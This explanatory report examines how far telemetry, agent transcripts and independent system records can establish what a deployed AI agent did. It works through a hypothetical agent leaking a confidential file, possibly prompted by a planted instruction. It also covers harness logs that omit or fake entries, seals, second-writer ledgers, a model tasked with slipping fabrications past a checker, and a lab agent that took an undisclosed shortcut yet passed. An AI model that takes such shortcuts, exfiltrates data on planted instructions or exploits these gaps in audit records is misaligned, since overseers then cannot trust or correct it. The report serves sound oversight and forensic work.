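# What telemetry, transcripts and authoritative records can prove about a deployed AI system

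## What overseers can see of a deployed AI system

Overseeing a deployed AI system means finding out what it did in actual use and whether it should have done it. The overseers may be the engineers who run the system, a company's compliance staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. They seldom watch the system act, and usually read records afterwards from three sources. Telemetry is the stream of events, timings and counts that running software emits for monitoring. A transcript is the text of one run of the AI system. System-level records are the entries that a mail gateway, database or similar system makes when an action takes effect there.

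Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that summarizes the documents in one folder and can send email, and one afternoon the agent sends a confidential file to an address outside the firm. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case much like this for teaching. There the email goes to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the log of the firm's authorization server, the system that issues permissions, contains none that covers this email. An overseer who hears of it might ask:

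- Did it happen? Did the file really leave, and was this the only time?
- Which model acted?
- Who started the run: an employee, a timer, another agent?
- Was it allowed?
- What caused it? A vague instruction could have, or a sentence planted in one of the documents, or a bug in the software around the model.
- Did anyone intend it?

How much an overseer can determine about any of these depends on which software handled the outgoing email, because each program leaves its own records.

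### The agent and its harness

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as send email, run code or call other services. The model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (here `send_email`) and supplies the recipient, message and attachment as arguments. Another program, the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as text. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until the model stops making tool calls.

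The harness, the code that calls tools on the model's behalf, usually also writes the log of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this double role.

The email in the example involves four pieces of software. The model outputs a request to send it, and the harness acts on the request. The authorization server should already have issued a grant, a logged permission that states what may be done and for whom. The mail gateway delivers the message. Only the authorization server and the mail gateway keep records that the harness does not write.

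### Telemetry

Much of the industry emits telemetry in formats set by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines the basic terms. A log is a timestamped message. A span records a single unit of work, with its name, timings and further details called attributes. A trace joins the spans of one request, usually as a tree. The tree for an agent run has a regular shape. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows it for the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top, a `chat` span below it for each call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span for each tool the agent used. Other products emit less. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, as does Claude Code, whose traces are still in beta.

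The leaked email would therefore appear as one `execute_tool` span among several. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which defines the field names, recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, while the arguments and result are opt-in. The document still has "Development" status, so details may change. With the default settings, an overseer can see when `send_email` ran, how long it took and whether it failed, but not the recipient or the file.

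The model's spans also contain little information. They record the name of the model requested, where available, ideally the name of the model that answered, and how much text it read and wrote. The provider field reflects the monitoring code's "best knowledge" and may not name the actual provider, since some services relay requests to other companies' models.

OpenTelemetry has decent reasons for leaving content out. Prompts and outputs are bulky and often private, and people checking whether a service is slow don't need to read its users' messages. Where volume or privacy is a concern in production, the project recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference on the span. An operator can also record everything on the span. Even then, the overseer may not see exactly what the model read, because the conventions let operators filter or truncate messages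 and use their own code to modify the content before it is recorded.

Telemetry also loses whole events, partly on purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Under head sampling, the software decides at the start whether to keep a trace, typically from the trace's identifier and a fixed percentage. Under tail sampling, it waits until it has all or most of the spans and then applies a rule, such as keeping every trace that contains an error. The email in the example went out without an error, so that rule would not select its trace. OpenTelemetry says that in high-volume systems a sampling rate of 1% or lower quite commonly represents the other 99% very accurately, but that accuracy applies to the traffic as a whole and doesn't help with a single email. Sampling is optional. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, lists keeping every trace as the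 default, and OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data and there is no cheap storage for the unsampled data.

Some gaps in telemetry are unintentional. Under the specification in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, finished spans wait in a queue that holds 2,048 by default, and the software drops any further spans while the queue is full. It exports spans in batches of up to 512 by default and discards a batch if its export fails. A busy agent or a network fault can therefore cause the loss of the `execute_tool` span an overseer needs, and the neighbouring spans won't show that it is missing. A tool that the firm's developers wrote themselves may emit no span at all unless they added the monitoring code by hand.

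Engineers built telemetry for debugging, to find slow calls and retry loops and to raise alerts. Its limits as evidence are not defects for that purpose. The monitoring code sits inside the agent's own software, the operator decides what it captures, and whoever administers the log store can delete entries and set how long they are kept. Retention can be very short. Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offers only a rolling window of recent log entries with no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

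Requests are harder to trace when several agents share a job. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. If another agent had asked the email agent to send the file, an overseer would have to join their logs to find out who started it.

### The transcript

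The transcript contains what default telemetry leaves out: the user's instructions, the model's output, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In the example, an overseer could read the press address in the tool call. If one of the documents contained a sentence telling the agent to mail the folder to a journalist, the transcript would include that sentence too.

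Records of outcomes alone can fail to show what went wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an example from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's mean, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

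Reading transcripts is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading for one easy question. With thousands of runs a day, overseers will read only a sample of transcripts. The material is also scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls and memory, and even users who have all of it often cannot work out why the agent chose a tool or changed its strategy midway. Passi and Singh argue that asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

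Harnesses usually log every model call, tool call and use of memory, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). People use these logs to debug or audit the system, and the system uses them too, as when a failed call prompts a note in the agent's memory. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly capture inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer capture the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Some analysis tools infer the missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, so they show overseers a reconstruction that the agent never produced.

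Records can also omit tool calls. Dai and colleagues tested SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. Of all 365 unaltered records they compared, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The faulty records look as orderly as the accurate ones, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had separately recorded the traffic outside the harness. In the email case, a harness like this could omit a rejected first attempt to send the file to three addresses at once, and an overseer would see only a single email that might look accidental.

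In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness writes the run record. Whoever operates the harness normally also holds the transcript, as an ordinary file or database entry, and can edit or delete it unless it has further protection. Retention varies by operator and vendor. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations require log access and clear retention duties in the contract before adopting an agent, because otherwise they would depend on the vendor's goodwill after an incident.

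### The mail gateway and the authorization server

The gateway's short entry typically gives a time, a sender, a recipient and what happened to the message. In Zhao's case the gateway also computes a hash of each attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so an overseer can match the delivered file against the confidential one without opening either. A real counterpart is the message trace in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Petri's *New Message Trace Experience Coming to Exchange Online* describes how the trace shows whether the service received, delivered, delayed or blocked a message. Administrators use it to troubleshoot mail problems and confirm deliveries.

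According to Microsoft's *Message trace FAQ*, administrators can search 90 days of this history, ten days at a time. The search command returns only the last 48 hours by default. A firm that first hears of the email from a journalist four months later will no longer find it there. Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM542929* (2025) gave December 2026 as the date from which organizations could choose among several retention periods.

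The authorization server's log covers an earlier step: it shows which grants the server issued, what they were for, and who approved them. In the example, it contains no grant for the email, although the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window. An overseer with only the agent's log might well have concluded that somebody had approved sending the email and closed the matter.

The mail gateway and the access-control system exist to run the business, and their value for oversight is largely a by-product. Neither log contains the prompt, the model's output or the text of the document that may have prompted the agent to act. An access grant shows that someone approved the permission, but not whether anyone used it or what the approver understood. The gateway's entry may not even establish that the agent sent the message. Zhao lists this among the gaps to close and proposes that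 the gateway record which client program sent each message.

System-level records have an advantage over the other two sources because the harness does not write them, but that alone does not make them the standard for checking the other two. An authoritative record is one fit to settle a stated claim. Its writer must be outside the control of the party being checked, and the record must be protected against later change and complete for that claim. The same log can therefore be authoritative for one claim but not for another.

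A well-protected gateway log is enough for a manager at the firm who is checking whether the agent sent the file to the press address. It may not be enough for a regulator who is checking the firm, because the firm's own IT department runs the gateway and exports the log. Nor can the log prove that no confidential file left the firm in March, because it covers only email, and an agent with web access could have uploaded a file to a sharing site. In another part of Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorization server's log, so the lack of a recorded grant for that hour is not evidence that nobody approved anything.

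Legislation has so far left it to others to match records to claims. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime but, as Zhao points out, does not specify which records would settle any particular claim. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

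## What makes a record authoritative

A record is authoritative for a claim only if its writer is independent, it is protected against unnoticed changes, and it is complete. A record can meet one condition and fail another. A harness can sign its transcript to protect it against later edits, but the transcript still doesn't have an independent writer. A gateway log has a more independent writer, but it may be an ordinary file that any administrator can edit.

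Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries, and completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. Software can check integrity by calculation from the entries, but an unrecorded event leaves nothing in the file to check. Evidence of completeness therefore has to come from how the system is built, for example from a design in which all outgoing mail must pass through the gateway.

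### Seals on a three-entry log

A seal is a signature, hash chain or checksum that shows whether a record has changed since its writer produced it. Suppose the harness logged the afternoon's run like this:

```
1  14:02  read forecast.pdf
2  14:03  emailed forecast.pdf to the press address
3  14:05  finished
```

Later, somebody wants entry 2 to show a colleague's address instead.

A hash chain can expose the edit. H stands for the function that computes a text's hash, or fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. The harness computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

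```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
```

If someone edits entry 2, h2 and h3 no longer match. But a person who can edit the file can usually recompute the fingerprints too. They can also delete entry 3, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The chain protects the log only if somebody else has a copy of h3.

A signature on h3 prevents an intruder who lacks the signing key from passing off an edited record as the original, but the operator normally holds the key and can sign the edited version.

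To guard against later edits by the operator, the harness can send the fingerprint h3 to an outside timestamping service at 14:06. The service signs h3 together with the time, and doesn't need to see the log. If the operator edits the log the following week, it will no longer match the stamp, and a new stamp would carry the later date. However, the operator could still prepare two versions on the day, have both stamped, and decide later which to show to whom.

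A transparency log makes that harder. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. It is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. A service accepts signed statements, adds them to a sequence that nobody can reorder or delete from, and returns a receipt. Everyone with access to the log sees the same sequence, so an auditor who reads it would find both versions under the operator's name. The receipt lets anyone check that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. In the standard's example log of eight entries, three further fingerprints are enough to tie one entry to the fingerprint of the whole log. Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites, already works this way.

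The table shows which changes an auditor could detect as the firm adds each protection to the ones before it.

| What happens | Hash chain | + signature | + outside timestamp | + transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits entry 2 and leaves the fingerprints alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An intruder edits entry 2 and recomputes the chain | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The operator edits entry 2 a week later and signs again | no | no | yes | yes |
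| The operator seals two versions on the day | no | no | no | yes |
| The harness never writes entry 2 | no | no | no | no |

In the last row, the harness chains "read forecast.pdf" directly to "finished", signs the result, has it stamped and registers it. Every check passes. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only who made a statement, and that the maker can submit some statements and withhold others. Seals on a party's own log therefore cannot support a claim that the party never broke a rule, as Zhao argues.

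*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents, with a hash chain and optional signatures, to meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements. The format would make later edits easier to detect, but if the harness supplies the entries, an auditor still can't tell what the harness left out.

### What seals and careful readers miss

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep their own append-only log, which accepts additions but no edits, and one of these adds a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen have no such log.

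A language model did the auditing and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. No person re-judged this property. Two people re-judged other properties and agreed with the auditing model on 26 of 33 verdicts, one verdict short of the study's 80% threshold. The sample also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

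The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of the coding harness aider and made aider write false entries. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never produced, stating that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because it hashes whatever the harness writes.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot what the seal doesn't detect. They ran fourteen coding tasks twice in each of five harnesses, 140 runs in all, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight tasks re-create failures from production incidents, and six come from a public benchmark of software bugs. Sonnet 5 itself, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro then read the logs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which was written by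 a harness.

The models were good at diagnosing faults. Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%, but none exceeded 17% when given only the final code. They were much worse at noticing false logs. The researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, changing a failed test to a passed one) or added an event that never happened. Twenty human annotators judged the same copies, with three annotators per copy.

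| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the altered logs, but it also called two in five of the clean logs altered. These rates apply to fairly careful forgeries. The researchers revised their alteration script over five rounds, until Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Clumsier edits would presumably be easier to catch.

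Omissions were especially hard to detect. Sonnet 5 noticed 39% of them, the human annotators 35% and DeepSeek 22%. When asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It caught the invented paragraph all 14 times, probably because the log contained no test output to support the claim. A stronger model might catch more such inconsistencies, but if an omission leaves the log consistent, even a perfect reader can't detect it from the log alone.

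The models also overstated how well their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label them. A mechanical rule then counted a passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. The rule was lenient, since it accepted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Even so, it counted only 69% of Sonnet 5's citations as corroborated, while the model had labelled 87% that way, a gap of 18 points. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. The researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Sonnet 5 on new runs driven by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found 30. Five people who checked 100 of the rule's labels agreed with 82, and where they disagreed about corroboration they were mostly stricter than the rule. Overseers who use a model to review transcripts should therefore not rely on its account of how well supported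 its findings are.

### A second writer

A second writer is a party or system that records the same events independently of the harness. Dai and colleagues recorded events at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and another process recorded every program that started, its exit code and every file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, with an outside timestamp.

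A short program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions, treating text found only in the ledger as an omission and text found only in the log as a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison has to be mechanical because the model readers named the fault no more often when the researchers gave them the ledger.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean logs flagged as containing false text |
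|---|---|---|
| aider runs falsified as they happened | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies, compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| New runs, each log read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms matter as much as the zeros. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. Most of the 37 had one harmless cause. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model-traffic part of the ledger has no copy to match. The researchers had anticipated this for one log format and extended the exemption to two others after reading the records. An auditor using only the original list would have falsely flagged about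 a third of the honest logs.

Every rule for the GPT-5.5 runs was committed before the first run, which makes the zero credible. The rules weren't too loose to fire either, since each of 199 clean logs produced an alarm when checked against the ledger of a different run. But these rules had already benefited from the earlier mistakes. Each log format needs its own short set of rules, so an auditor working with an unfamiliar harness should probably expect something closer to the 37 at first. The check for omissions also flagged 15 clean GPT-5.5 logs, all for real gaps where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

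The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. All 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence anywhere. A repaired rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

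The ledger has no independent source for the prompts that a harness writes, and for a run's final tool output it holds only the exit code of the program that produced it. The proxy's copy of the model traffic is only as accurate as what the harness sends. In 14 further runs, the researchers arranged for a failed test to reach both the model and the log as a pass. Eleven of these runs had a failed test, and the false pass entered the proxy's copy. The operating system's exit codes exposed all eleven, with no false alarms on 14 control runs. In two of the runs, the bug was still there at the end. Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the harness's log alone, but got both wrong when it also had the ledger. These are only two cases, but they illustrate how a second record whose content comes from the same writer as the first can make a claim look better supported without adding evidence.

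The second writer's location therefore matters. For the leaked email, a proxy on the model traffic would show that the model requested the message, but only the gateway would show that it went out. For actions on a computer, the operating system's kernel is a natural place, because programs must go through it to open files or start other programs. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a way of running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, to read an agent's encrypted network traffic and system calls, and reports minimal overhead. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to trace which process touched which file, since one high-level instruction can set off many operations that never appear in the agent's own log.

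Completeness also requires closing the other routes. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers confined each harness to a network whose only exit led through the proxy, and no connection got out any other way. Without that confinement, the ledger would have recorded only the traffic that happened to use the proxy.

### The IETF draft on auditing agents

A coding sandbox has one operator, but agents on the open internet pass work to agents that belong to other companies, so no single recorder can follow a task from start to finish. In May, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed a design for this case. The 7 September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), extends the design beyond AI to other delegated software.

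It is a draft by two individuals, not a formal standard. In July the IETF declined a request for a meeting session on the topic, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

The September version gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To find out which of the three went wrong, the draft proposes four types of record:

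- Interaction records hold what passed between people and agents, such as prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. They also cover conversations between agents.
- Action records hold events at the boundary where an action took effect, such as the airline's system issuing the ticket.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, for what, and within which limits.
- Authorization transition records show each change in what an agent may do, including grants, extensions, revocations and expiries. Read in order, they show what it was allowed to do at any moment.

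A shared identifier stays with the task and links its records. In the leaked-email case, the confirmation in the chat window would be an interaction record, and the gateway's entry would be an action record. There would be no authorization transition record extending the agent's permission to this email, and a reviewer looking at the other two records could see that it was missing.

The draft then adds two optional protections, attestation and transparency. Attestation is used to check that a record is authentic by tying it to the software and configuration that produced it. The evidence ranges from the producer's own signature to a check by an outside verifier. Transparency uses a log of the kind that Birkholz and colleagues describe to check that the record existed as claimed. For a gateway entry, attestation could show that the expected gateway software produced it, and a receipt from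 the log could show that it existed in its present form by 14:06. An auditor could have both for every entry and still not know whether an entry is missing.

The draft relies on separate parties each keeping records to make the overall record complete, but its wording is inconsistent about where action records come from. One passage has the agent generate them. Others place them at the boundary where the action takes effect, and require services to record requests as they observed them, regardless of what the agent reports. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, because only the service's records come from a party other than the agent.

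The draft also lets the agent's host process act as the recorder, and treats registration in a transparency log as one remedy for the resulting conflict of interest. Registration would stop the host from changing a record later, but it would not help if the host never recorded the action. The September version adds an option in which each agent keeps its own audit store and sends records to the stores of the agents it deals with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agent's operator than an external store would. They also list cases that the design does not solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary and operators who collude across all the roles.

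### Objections to a second writer

A second writer's record can be wrong. The ledger in the Hearsay study had faults. One log containing 4.5 million null characters crashed both recording processes, and the researchers had to rebuild that run's chain from the files on disk. Two records can also differ when nobody has tampered with either. The coding harness cline stores long file reads in shortened form, so 6 of its 28 clean GPT-5.5 logs failed to match what the model had received. An overseer can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but may need a third source to find out which record is wrong, if either is. Having two records is still better than having a single log, because there is nothing to compare a single log against to reveal its errors.

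The objection about control is more serious. Whoever owned the ledger's database could have removed its protections and rewritten it, and Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator for most of their results. To address this, they compared the ledger with copies that the operator does not hold. The model's provider had stored all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. With two other harnesses, which stream their requests, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. They tested only one provider, and the method fails when the provider is the party under examination, as when an AI company runs agents on its own models.

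Like the gateway log, a ledger that the firm's own engineers run may satisfy a manager but not a regulator. A regulator who suspects the firm needs at least one record that the firm cannot rewrite, such as the provider's copy or the receiving mail server's log. Having an outside party timestamp entries promptly also helps, because a dishonest operator would then have to falsify the ledger before anyone had asked about the event.

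The measured overhead is modest. The ledger mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus the rules for each log format. The ledger needs 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checks. The researchers' version used 2.78 times because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each rewrite. Confining the harnesses caused no failed model calls. But these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes under one operator. The study doesn't estimate the cost of keeping records for months, employing staff to follow up mismatches, or hiring an outside company to hold the copies.

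The privacy risk is harder to quantify. A second writer that copies all model traffic holds another copy of every prompt, customer detail and confidential document, which must also be protected. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to let parties register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere under their own controls. The registration still reveals that an interaction took place and when. Auditors follow a task across companies using an identifier, which those companies can also use to track the user. The draft suggests encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it or, where nobody needs to join the records, using a different one for each service.

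An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a conversation is the original only while someone still has the conversation. Once the firm deletes the text, the receipt still proves that some record existed at 14:06, but nobody can recover the record's contents from it.

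## What forensic standards allow a record to prove

Suppose the agent in the email example sends its mail through an employee's account, and the firm accuses her of leaking the file. The gateway's entry lists her account as the sender. Even if the entry is genuine, unaltered and part of a complete log, she may have had nothing to do with the message. Forensic scientists have long dealt with the same problem, that a genuine trace may not prove an accusation, and their methods apply fairly directly to logs.

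### Source, activity and offence

In *A hierarchy of propositions* (1998), Cook, Evett and colleagues at Britain's Forensic Science Service sorted the claims in a criminal case into three levels. A source-level claim is about where a trace came from, such as whether glass on a suspect's jumper came from a certain broken window. An activity-level claim is about what someone did, such as whether the suspect broke the window. An offence-level claim is about whether someone committed a crime, such as burglary. Each claim is paired with a rival, such as that the glass came from somewhere else, because a scientist can only judge how well a finding supports an explanation by comparing that explanation with an alternative.

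Later writers added a sub-source level below the source, activity and offence levels. The value of a finding depends heavily on the level of the claim, according to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *4.7 Hierarchy of propositions*. Scientists often work at source level because they have good methods for it, such as comparing measurements of recovered glass with those of a broken window, according to the centre's *4.10 Source level propositions*. Courts usually care more about activity, which is logically closer to the offence.

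Evidence that supports a claim at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next, because each step needs information that the trace doesn't contain. A scientist can't go from "this glass came from that window" to "he broke it" without knowing how much glass lands on a person who breaks a window, how long it stays there, and how much a bystander would pick up. A court then has to know whose window it was before it can conclude that he committed burglary, because a householder who has locked himself out may break his own.

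The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for practitioners, uses the case of Barry George to discuss activity-level claims, which are claims about what someone did. In 2001 a jury convicted George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, after hearing that a particle in his coat pocket could have come from the fatal cartridge. On appeal in 2007, forensic scientists put the chance of finding such a particle at about 1 in 100 if he had fired the gun and about 1 in 100 if he had not. The particle's chemistry had not changed, but because the two probabilities were about equal, the particle did not help show whether he had fired the gun. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him.

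The levels apply to the leaked email as follows:

| Level | Claim | Rival claim | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | This account sent the message | Another account sent it under a forged address | The gateway's login record |
| Activity | The agent sent it | A person using the account sent it | The program that submitted the message; the model's tool calls |
| Offence | The sending was wrongful | The firm had permitted it | Grants, policies and the law |

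The gateway was built to provide evidence on the source-level question, and it does that well. An investigator who concludes from its entry alone that "the employee sent the file" is making a higher-level claim without any additional evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the finding would be under each of two rival claims:

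```
LR = P(finding, if the claim is true) / P(finding, if the rival is true)
```

Suppose the gateway records which client program submitted each message, as Zhao proposes, and the entry for the leaked email has the agent's identifier. Mail from the agent carries the identifier with probability 0.9, because a relay occasionally strips it. Mail from a person carries it with probability 0.03, because staff sometimes send messages from the agent's console. The identifier is therefore 0.9 / 0.03 = 30 times as probable when the agent sent the message as when a person did.

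That doesn't make it thirty times more probable that the agent sent it. The conclusion also depends on how plausible each claim was beforehand:

```
odds after the finding = odds before it × LR
```

If the agent sends 1% of the mail from this account, it sends 100 of every 10,000 messages, and 90 of those carry its identifier. People send the other 9,900, and 297 of those also carry the identifier. So the agent sent only 90 of the 387 messages with the identifier, or 23%. If the agent sends half of the account's mail, the figure is 97%. Treating the likelihood ratio, here 30, as the final odds is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

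The identifier provides no information about why the agent sent the file. The mail software attaches it with probability 0.9 whether the agent meant to harm the firm or misread an instruction, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so any inference about the agent's aims needs different evidence.

The ratio also depends on the accuracy of the two probabilities. The firm can measure the 0.9 by having the agent send test messages. The 0.03 is harder to estimate because it depends on the people involved and what they wanted. An employee who meant to blame the agent would make sure the identifier was there. If the rival claim is that an employee did this, the denominator is close to 1 and the ratio falls from 30 to about 0.9.

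Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings if the findings are independent under each claim. A harness's transcript and telemetry are usually not independent, because the same software wrote both. If each seems to give a ratio of 30, their combined ratio may be little more than 30, not the 900 that multiplying would give. Records kept by separate organizations, like those that OpenAI and Hugging Face matched after the break-in of July 2026, come closer to independence.

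Putting a number on a likelihood ratio can make it look more precise than it is. Glass examiners have surveys of how often glass turns up on people's clothes, but nobody has published anything comparable for client identifiers. In *R v T* (2010), a case about shoe prints, the English Court of Appeal objected to likelihood ratios calculated without firm data. For agent logs, it will often be more honest to report "much more probable" than "30". Estimating the ratio is still worthwhile, because the investigator has to name the rival claim and consider what the log would look like if that claim were true.

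### Collecting and keeping the log

An investigator who mishandles a log can destroy its value as evidence. Two widely used guides cover the handling of digital evidence: SP 800-86 (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012).

NIST divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Before collecting anything, the investigator ranks the sources by likely value, how soon the data will disappear, and how much effort it takes to get. For the leaked email, the most urgent source would probably be the temporary machine on which the agent ran, since operators often delete such machines when a run ends, while the gateway's history lasts for weeks. The investigator then copies the data, hashes the original and the copy to confirm that they match, and from then on works only on the copy.

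A chain of custody records who held the evidence from collection onwards, when they held it, and what they did with it. Under ISO/IEC 27037, the record should include an identifier for each item, the name of everyone who accessed it, the time and place of access, the reason for taking it out of storage, and an explanation of any unavoidable change to it. The record is meant to let someone who distrusts the investigator retrace the steps.

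The ISO standard also distinguishes between collecting a device and acquiring a copy of its data. A hosted mail service has no device to collect, so the investigator searches a live system that belongs to the vendor, and the result depends on how the search was worded. An investigator who searches Exchange Online on the third day and forgets its 48-hour default will export a file without the leaked email, even if they hash the file correctly, store it securely and document every step. The notes should therefore include the exact search, the time zone, the account that ran it and that account's permissions.

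The chain of custody begins only when the investigator collects the log, so it preserves any false entries already in the log along with the true ones.

### The log in an American court

A party that offers a log in a US federal court has to deal with two separate questions. Authentication is about whether the log is what the party says it is. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements that people made outside court to prove that what they said is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine a speaker who isn't there. Five provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most for agent logs:

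| Rule | What it does | In the leaked-email case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | A party can authenticate a record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system gives accurate results | An engineer testifies about how the gateway logs mail |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate can replace that testimony | The engineer signs a certificate instead |
| 902(14) | A certificate can authenticate copied data, normally through matching hashes | The investigator certifies the copy of the log |
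| 803(6) | Business records that contain people's statements are admissible if staff made them promptly and routinely, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy | A ticket in which a manager noted an approval |
| 801(d)(2) | The hearsay rule does not protect a party from its own statements | A regulator uses the manager's message against the firm |

To authenticate a log, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. The jury can still decide that the log is wrong. A certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) doesn't settle objections other than authenticity.

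Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) makes accuracy part of showing that a record is genuine. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule's wording conflates authenticity with accuracy. In an October 2025 memo, the reporter to the federal committee on evidence rules warned that abolishing the provision could have unintended effects on simpler machine-made evidence.

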